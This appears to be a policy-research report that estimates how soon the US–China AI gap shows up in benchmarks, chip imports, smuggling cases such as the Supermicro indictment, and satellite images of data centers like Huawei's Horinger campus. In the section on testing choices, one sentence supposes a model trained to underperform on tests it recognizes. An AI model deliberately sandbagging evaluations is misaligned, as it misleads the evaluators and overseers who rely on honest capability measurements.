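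The open–closed gap and the national gap could diverge again. If a Chinese company stopped publishing the weights of its best model and sold access instead, the open–closed gap would widen while the national gap stayed the same. A strong open release by an American company would narrow the open–closed gap without changing the national one. A trigger for policy toward China should therefore use the national comparison, even though the open–closed comparison is updated more often.

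### Correcting for withheld models

Every estimate so far dates a capability by when the public could see it. Suppose the leader first has a model at some level of capability at time *L* and releases it after withholding it for *w_L* months. The follower first has a model at the same level at time *F* and withholds it for *w_F* months. The public gap is the time between the two releases:

public gap = (*F* + *w_F*) − (*L* + *w_L*).

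The true gap is *F* − *L*. Rearranging gives

true gap = public gap + *w_L* − *w_F*.

If the public gap is 4 months, and the leader withholds for 3 months and the follower for 1, the true gap is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. If the leader instead withholds for 1 month and the follower for 5, the true gap is 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, although the follower still appears four months behind in public. A four-month pause would leave the leader two months ahead in the first case and four months behind in the second.

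The American developers discussed above withheld models for 1 to 3.5 months in 2026, and most of those figures are lower bounds. There are no comparable dates for Chinese developers. If the public gap is 6 months and Chinese withholding could be 0 to 5 months, the true gap is between 2 and 9.5 months, and two-thirds of that range comes from the uncertainty about Chinese withholding.

Each government can measure what its own country's companies are holding back far better than what the other country's companies are. CAISI's July assessment lists results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use, next to those for GLM-5.2. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 78 and Mythos Preview 80. American officials can therefore see what American companies are holding back, at least when the companies cooperate. Chinese officials must guess at this,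 though they are better placed to learn what Chinese companies are holding back.

The formula works only if both withholding times refer to the same level of capability. If a developer never releases a model, it has no withholding time until a later public model matches its capability. A change in release timing can also look like a change in relative progress. If Chinese laboratories began withholding models for two months longer, the public gap would grow by two months even though no laboratory had slowed down.

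### Where the scores themselves go wrong

A model can score well on a public test because its training data included the questions, or because its developer tuned it toward that kind of question. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones. CAISI found the same pattern when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, they scored 74 and 79 percent. On PortBench, a test of translating programs between programming languages that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 60 percent.

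However, exposure to the questions can't explain all of the difference. On CAISI's public collection of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 46 percent, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. Perhaps DeepSeek had trained less for hacking.

Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models from two months earlier, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. Selective publication could produce this difference without any false numbers, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark. Suppose a model trails by 6 months on average, and the gap is normally distributed across tests with a standard deviation of 3 months. If the developer publishes only the better half of its results, the average gap will appear to be 3.6 months, even though every published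 result is accurate. CAISI avoided this error by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results.

Some tests are now so easy that they no longer separate the models. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on CAISI's Stanford mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 95.0, although Mythos Preview was far stronger at programming and hacking. The set has 58 problems, so each is worth 1.7 points.

Score gaps also shrink as models approach the top of a test, even if the difference in ability stays the same. In CAISI's formula, a model with three times its rival's odds of success solves 75 percent of the tasks when the rival solves 50 percent. Once both have improved and the rival solves 90 percent, the same advantage yields 96 percent, so the gap falls from 25 percentage points to 6.

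Percentage gaps are a poor basis for policy. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 3 percent in early October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The estimate is based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the best LiveBench score rises. Later in the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 47 points for the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index and 65 for the best American one. New American models account for part of the difference between the two reports, but Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that lowered the Chinese models' standing.

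Another problem is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that the first gains abilities its developer did not have to discover. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on 20 November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny this, according to Tom's Hardware, and the committee is arguing for penalties.

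A distilled model's benchmark score may accurately reflect what the model can do, but it doesn't show how fast the developer could advance alone. A laboratory that depends on distillation can't copy a model before it gets access to it, so its progress depends on when the leader releases models. If American companies withheld their models for longer or blocked the copying, the gap could widen quickly. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of a nine-month gap if the current restrictions hold, up from three to six months.

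Copying can also leave a model with uneven abilities. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results on browser attacks. That is plausible, because American developers block much of this work in their public models, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from. But the test results alone don't establish that distillation is a reason.

Finally, the score depends on how the tester runs the model. Suppose a model scores 60 percent with the tester's standard software and 97 percent with its developer's software, which manages what information stays in the model's context. If an analyst tested one country's model with the standard software and an equally good rival with its developer's software, the software would account for the entire 37-point gap.

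Smaller testing choices also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends. Its score on the browser-attack benchmark was 21 percent in CAISI's own July assessment and 24 percent in the joint one dated two weeks later. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests it recognizes, and then even a careful tester would report too low a score.

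### What a test of a downloadable model can establish

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Its results show that by 16 June at the latest, Z.ai had a model that could do at least this well on these tasks. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. Z.ai may be capable of more, because a better setup might improve the model's scores and the company may have kept back a stronger model.

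Even when every number in a developer's own benchmark table is correct, the table shows only that the model did well on the tests the developer chose to publish, under conditions the developer set. Without the weights, an outsider also can't confirm that the developer tested the same model it sells.

Independent testing adds little to the observation lag. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after that model's release, but the report includes a market value from 17 July, so the published version came at least 31 days after release. If a Chinese laboratory withheld a model for five months and CAISI then took one month to test it, American officials would have a usable report six months after the capability first existed.

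## How soon do chip imports and chip production come to light?

A country needs chips before it can train a model, so counting its chips can give warning of a capability before any test could measure it. How much warning depends on how the country gets its computing power. China uses legal imports, smuggling, rented machines in other countries and its own factories, and outsiders learn of each at a different speed.

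| Channel | Usual delay before outsiders have a figure | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | One to three months | Who ends up using the chips |
| Smuggling | Eight months to more than two years for a prosecuted case; four to six months after year-end for a national estimate | Probably most of the volume |
| Computing rented abroad | No regular figure; three months in one case that reached the press | How much Chinese companies rent, and what they run on it |
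| Domestic production | No regular count of chips; analysts estimate a year at a time | Factory yields, stockpiles and parts bought under another name |

### Legal imports

The US government can learn of a licensed export before it happens, because the seller has to apply for permission. Other observers wait for customs statistics, which most trading countries publish a few weeks after each month ends. Taiwan recorded $1.87 billion of computer systems shipped to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The researcher Lennart Heim noticed the jump, Tom's Hardware reported. But he could not tell from the statistics whether the machines were meant for Malaysian data centers or for China.

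Company accounts reveal chip production nearly as quickly. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI chips* that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, had doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters. The estimate came five weeks after the third quarter ended if Epoch meant the calendar quarter, or three months after if it meant Broadcom's financial quarter, which ends around the start of August.

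Smuggled chips can maintain China's supply of computing power when legal imports fall. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American rules, before Washington began to require a license for it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. An analyst who followed only legal sales would have seen China's supply shrink, but the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July.

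Analysts can find traces of smuggling by comparing both trading countries' customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under US export controls, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The difference could also come from how countries record trade. Importing countries often record where goods were made, and exporting countries where they were sent first, so a Malaysian server sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Epoch AI published the comparison on 17 September 2026, more than eight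 months after the period ended.

### Estimating what smugglers brought in

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 29 April 2026) gives the fullest public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and the upper end would be more than half.

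Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total smuggled twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale. Each estimate comes from a simulation that draws a random value for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the spread of results.

Epoch listed 12 alleged cases of chip diversion that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, and Epoch's estimate allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates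 illicit trade, later traced Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that the ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is weak evidence about where the chips are.

Epoch then assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and cut the whole list by about 20 percent to account for false or overstated reports. Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

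Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch allowed for 38 to 150 that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, each normally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips, and added about a fifth for purchases made without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 chips and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

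The combined figure averages random draws from the two simulations, with more weight on diversion. Its median is still closer to the resale figure, because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging lets those totals raise more of the combined draws. Averaging also narrows the interval, since a very high draw from one simulation is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share some evidence. Five small cases appear in both, and the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale may include some of the Supermicro servers. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

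### What the detection rate does to the total

Epoch's median assumption is that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power. It drew on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 percent. It assumes a higher rate than for some other kinds of illicit trade because catching a repeat smuggler also uncovers the earlier shipments. Its 90 percent range for the share detected is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote, and Epoch does not explain the difference.

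Dividing the 282,000 known H100-equivalents by a 25 percent detection rate gives 1.1 million, about twice Epoch's median for diversion, mainly because Epoch discounts the known cases first. If three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the known total falls to about 191,000. Taking off another 20 percent for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. The table shows both numbers divided by different detection rates.

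| Detection rate | 282,000 alleged, divided by the rate | 153,000 after discounts, divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The discounts explain most of the mismatch. The remaining gap between 610,000 and 530,000 comes from the simulation, because the median of many random combinations can differ from the combination of the medians. Going from 10 to 80 percent changes the total eightfold, a far larger effect than anything else in the diversion estimate has. Using 60 percent instead of 80 lowers only the low end, by a quarter.

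A single percentage also obscures how heavily the evidence depends on one case. The Supermicro case, which prosecutors made public in March 2026, accounts for about half of the H100-equivalents on the list. An undiscovered scheme of that size would add more than the ten smaller cases combined. Small cases are hard to find even for specialists. C4ADS searched government records and trade data and identified 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years.

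Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) covered 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table gives medians compiled by Epoch AI, which do not add up exactly.

| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk, chips | Epoch AI, chips | CNAS and ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
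| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's total is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

The three estimates are within one another's error ranges, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS, so a mistake about the number of sellers in 2024 would affect all three. CNAS found 132 online listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Several brokers may well have advertised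 the same chips.

CNAS published its estimate for 2024 in June 2025. Epoch published its estimate for 2025 four months after the year ended, so a chip that crossed the border in January 2025 entered Epoch's count 15 months later.

### The Supermicro case by date

Supermicro is an American maker of servers, the machines that hold AI chips. American prosecutors have charged one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use, and that a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A broker has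 since pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant.

The purchases were already large in the quarter that ended in June 2024. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* cites the indictment's figure of $99.7 million in Supermicro revenue from Company-1 that quarter. The best-dated shipments came a year later. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. In August 2025, Supermicro's auditors visited a warehouse where the defendants had set out thousands of dummy servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates a Commerce Department inspection to that December.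 The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for the inspectors, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, and a court unsealed it two days later.

The unsealing came 308 days, or about ten months, after mid-May 2025. For any servers diverted in the first half of 2024, the delay was between 20 and 27 months.

The American government knew something earlier, but the public record does not show how much earlier. Epoch AI refers to a "long gap" between the indictment and a hold that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had placed on shipments to Company-1, but does not date the hold. The Justice Department does not mention one in its announcements. Supermicro's compliance staff also held up shipments at times, and the defendants allegedly got those holds lifted. The December inspection, seven months after the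 spring shipments, is therefore the firmest date for official interest. It may have been a routine check, or investigators may have been working on the case since long before.

Supermicro's accounts would not have revealed the scheme. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) estimates that Company-1 provided about 5 percent of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. American accounting rules require a company to disclose customers that provide 10 percent or more of its revenue, so Supermicro would not have had to disclose Company-1.

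The charges also left open who had received the servers. The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI strategy, and Alibaba as one of the eventual customers. Prosecutors had charged neither company by then. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) quotes a statement from Alibaba denying any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON. So a year after the shipments, an outside analyst still could not say with confidence which Chinese developer had gained computing power.

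Other prosecutions had similar delays. The U.S. Department of Justice accused two people of exporting chips through ALX Solutions, a California company. They were under arrest by August 2025, eight months after one of the shipments in the complaint. In March 2026 the department announced charges over server orders from 29 and 23 months earlier, in October 2023 and April 2024, although neither order went through. Counting chips from indictments will always be slow, because prosecutors need proof that will stand up in court and have reason to keep quiet until they have it.

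A license requirement would give officials earlier notice, because they would see an order before it ships. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the Commerce Department had said it would require licenses for advanced-chip shipments to five more countries, with an exception tied to American headquarters. Officials would still have to recognize a false buyer, and Company-1 had paperwork to show that it was the end user.

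### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips without importing any. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to build models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and carry the results home. No chips crossed into China, so customs had nothing to record. The Wall Street Journal revealed the trip in June, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025). Three months is a short delay for this subject, but the disclosure depended on reporters finding out.

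Renting of this kind is generally legal under American rules, within limits on who the customer is and what the chips are used for. Epoch leaves it out of the smuggling estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, around 9 million are available for commercial rent. That is the most Chinese customers could rent, not an estimate of how much they do rent. If they rented only 7 percent of it, they would have about as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

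Cloud companies have records of who pays them, though a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. American officials could learn much more by requiring these companies to verify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for this requirement and expresses hope that the government already has a credible secret estimate.

### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, does not publish how many it makes, so outsiders estimate the number from factory capacity, the share of chips that work, and the supply of the fast memory each chip needs. American officials judged that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, expects 2026 output equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, according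 to the Hudson Institute. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

These numbers may not contradict each other, but they are hard to compare because one counts chips, another counts B300-equivalents, and the third is a share of a single company's output. The Institute for Progress range is equal to 1 to 2 percent of American production, which includes chips from companies other than Nvidia. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei would make between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The top of that range is below Epoch's median estimate of 480,000 for the chips smuggled in 2025.

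Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Rated speed may not match performance in practice. Official Nvidia exports to China had paused.

Some of Huawei's chips contain parts made outside China. In October 2024 it emerged that the analysis firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. American rules barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, and it had apparently made them for another customer. An estimate based on the output of Chinese factories leaves out these dies. Huawei can also store them and sell the finished chips a year or two later, so its sales can rise without any improvement in its factories. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies,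 so a stock of 100,000 dies could supply up to 50,000 chips, a quarter of the American officials' upper estimate for 2025.

The Chinese government publishes national totals of computing power, usually in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. To convert such a total into a number of chips, an analyst must know the precision of the operations. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half as many on 16-bit numbers, and only 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers. A total of 100 exaflops could therefore represent 50,000, 100,000 or 1.5 million H100s. The totals may also include general-purpose servers and chips that are installed but idle. An analyst can use them to see the direction of growth if the definition stays the same from year to year, but not to check an estimate of the number of AI chips.

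Independent counts of Chinese systems are incomplete and late. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) published a comparison, based on Epoch AI's data, whose Chinese figures ended in July 2025. Its staff treated those figures as a lower bound and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

### From chips to models

Suppose a developer needs a year to install a shipment of chips, train a model on them and test it. If customs statistics reveal the shipment after two months, a rival government has ten months of warning. If the government instead learns of the chips from an indictment ten months after the shipment, it has two months. Chips are a leading indicator in both cases, but a government that needs six months to respond gets enough warning only from the customs statistics.

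Even a prompt and accurate count of chips doesn't show what they are used for. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions, or run recommendations for a shopping site. The number each buyer holds also matters. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If each buyer placed one order of 250, 100,000 smuggled chips would be spread over 400 buyers, none of whom could train a frontier model with them, though a single buyer with all 100,000 might. To estimate how many chips could be left over for a secret cluster, analysts have to subtract all these ordinary uses, which they know even less well than the total.

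Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which tracks who owns the world's AI chips, warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

### What China can read in American accounts

Chinese analysts have an easier task because most American cloud companies and chip designers are listed on stock exchanges, report their spending and sales to investors every quarter, and face penalties for false figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the group turns earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage into estimates of chips and computing power, which anyone in Beijing can download. On 14 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate came three and a half months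 after the date it covers.

These estimates contain errors too. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its estimate of the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. That was more than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China, but only about 5 percent of the world total. A 5 percent error would hardly change Beijing's picture of American capacity.

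The US is much less certain about how many AI chips China has. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. With smuggled chips, the total is between 1.5 and 2.8 million, not counting any rented abroad.

Beijing's advantage is limited to estimating the total number of chips. It can estimate from company filings how many chips Microsoft or Amazon has bought, but not how many of them OpenAI or Anthropic is using this month, or whether those chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

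## What can satellite images of data centers show, and when?

Large numbers of AI chips need a building, a power supply and cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Images can reveal a big data center a year or more before it starts operating. Analysts can usually use the cooling equipment to estimate the data center's electrical capacity to within a factor of 1.4. They can't see the chips or what the chips are doing, so they have to infer both from other evidence.

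### From a cleared field to an estimate of power

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually hear of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or older databases before they look for it in satellite images. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked through images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

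Analysts can miss a site that no news story, rumor or database mentions, especially one below 100 megawatts (MW). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to find without a lead.

To tell a data center from a warehouse, Epoch looks for three features together. Cooling units, which look like rectangles with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators form rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open gray slab with boxes and cables, but in China a building often covers it. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels ten meters wide, show cleared land and new buildings. Analysts need pixels of about 50 centimeters to recognize the equipment and 30 centimeters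 to count the fans on each cooling unit.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover them, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

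Epoch built that model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It uses the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space to estimate how much heat a unit can remove. Images of Google's data center in Omaha show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

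Epoch does not expect every estimate to be that close. A cooling tower removes more heat when its fans turn faster, and analysts can't measure fan speed from an image. Manufacturers' data suggest that the true capacity could be twice the model's estimate or half of it.

Two short formulas convert cooling into electricity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

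total facility power = IT power × peak overhead

IT power is the most power that the servers and other computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch normally sets the peak overhead at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. In Omaha, 210 MW of cooling would imply between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

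Epoch's errors in practice have been smaller than a factor of two. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data, so the model would probably be less accurate on a new site. A more cautious analysis puts 80 percent of its estimates of IT power within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

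The Federation of American Scientists compared Epoch's power estimates for Colossus, a data center in Memphis built by xAI, with the published capacity of 300 MW. The estimates ran from about 200 to 500 MW. The site has 200,000 chips, or one for every 1.5 kilowatts. At that ratio, an analyst working from the power estimates would have inferred between 130,000 and 330,000 chips. The study's author had worked on Epoch's database, so this was not an independent test.

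### From power to chips

An Nvidia H100 server holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Epoch adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the IT power to about 145 MW. With cooling and other overheads, the whole facility needs between 175 and 205 MW. A "200 MW data center" in a newspaper report could therefore hold about 100,000 H100s if the figure refers to the whole facility, or nearly 140,000 if it refers to IT power.

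An analyst with a satellite image does this calculation in reverse, and the result depends on the chip. Epoch AI publishes estimates of power and computing capacity for the largest sites, and its *Huawei Horinger* does the same for a Chinese site. The table applies the ratios of computing capacity to power from these estimates to a building with 145 MW of IT power.

| Chips in the building | Basis for the ratio | Computing capacity, H100-equivalents |
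|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | Huawei's Horinger site | 69,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | The calculation above | 100,000 |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana | 114,000 |
| Newer Nvidia chips | Colossus 2 in Tennessee | 172,000 |

The newer Nvidia chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's for the same power, a bigger difference than the uncertainty about fan speed. A site with more power may therefore have less computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

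These errors multiply. If the 145 MW estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 and the analyst doesn't know which of the four kinds of chip is inside, the building could hold anywhere from 49,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch narrows this range by considering which chips the owner had recently bought, assuming that a chip enters service one quarter after its sale. This works well for Google, which uses its own chips. It is riskier for a Chinese company that might have bought smuggled Nvidia chips, because a building with the same cooling could hold far more computing capacity with those chips than with the Huawei chips an analyst might assume.

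### How much warning construction gives

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The low end was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which was still under construction. Epoch AI records the earliest date on which it expects a site to have reached each milestone, so the real times may be somewhat longer.

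Builders install the chips near the end of construction. Epoch assumes it takes about three months to fill a finished building with servers, so an observer who notices the ground being cleared may learn of the site long before anyone can train a model there. But builders can change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Epoch's forecasts from that November show how uncertain a site's finishing date can be even when construction is well under way. Epoch expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026, with Microsoft's site near Atlanta only barely doing so. At the end of November 2026, its database listed 636 MW of IT power for that site and 676 MW for Meta's Prometheus site. Facility power is typically 1.3 times IT power, which puts the two sites at about 830 and 880 MW, both below 1 GW. Construction may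 have slipped, or Epoch may have revised its estimates of the sites' power.

Company schedules can be worse. The Federation of American Scientists tracked a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in a series of images. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still appears to have been unfinished in August, though nearly complete. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April it had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, about 15 months after the site was originally supposed to be running.

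Images of the same site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, show two fenced construction yards but nothing that indicates a data center. Early images can thus give long warning that something is under construction, but the equipment that identifies an AI site appears much later.

Once a data center is finished, its appearance changes little. Parked cars show that staff are there, and moving fans show that the building is giving off heat. Thermal images might help measure how heavily a site is being used. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with 3.5-meter resolution in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing such images on data centers. But even a perfect heat reading would not show whether a site was training a model or answering millions of customers' questions.

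### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch's most detailed Chinese case study, published on 6 November 2026, covers Huawei's campus in Horinger, a development zone in Inner Mongolia. The table gives estimates of the capacity in operation on each date.

| Date | What Epoch saw | Estimated IT power and computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing in three zones, after an official ceremony | None |
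| 24 February 2025 | Buildings 1 and 4 structurally complete, except for several cooling towers on Building 4 | None |
| 11 June 2025 | Moving fans at Building 1 | 42 MW, 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| 5 March 2026 | Apparent water vapor above Building 1; cooling towers but no vapor at Building 4, and a crane over the building | Unchanged |
| 12 May 2026 | Moving fans and parked cars at Building 4 | 87 MW, 41,000 |
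| 18 August 2026 | Moving fans at Building 5 | 170 MW, 81,000 |

Epoch can detect moving fans in a still image because the satellite's camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade leaves colored traces. Epoch can date a building's start only to within the gap between two images, so Building 4 could have started at any time in the 68 days between 5 March and 12 May.

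The first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, so a government watching Horinger from the start could have had a long warning. Evidence of the site's eventual computing capacity came much later. Epoch's report appeared 80 days after the August image and almost 17 months after the first building began running. A government could shorten that delay by analyzing new images as they arrive.

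*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's AI capacity at up to 286 MW of IT power. Epoch used the cooling equipment to tell AI buildings from ordinary ones, and excluded the North Zone because it lacks the heavy cooling that AI chips need. The figure covers four buildings, three of which were running, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch checked the estimate against the substation, which suggested 304 MW, and the backup generators, which suggested 230 MW. The agreement supports the estimate of electrical capacity, but not the estimate of how many chips are installed.

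Epoch needed two further assumptions for that. The first is that 76 percent of the racks hold equipment, a rate reported for the whole Horinger zone rather than for Huawei's campus. The site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000 if Huawei had filled all its racks, and 53,000 if it had filled half of them, but the buildings would look much the same from above.

The second assumption is about the type of chip. Epoch used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The inference is fairly safe because Huawei makes its own chips and has good reason to use them.

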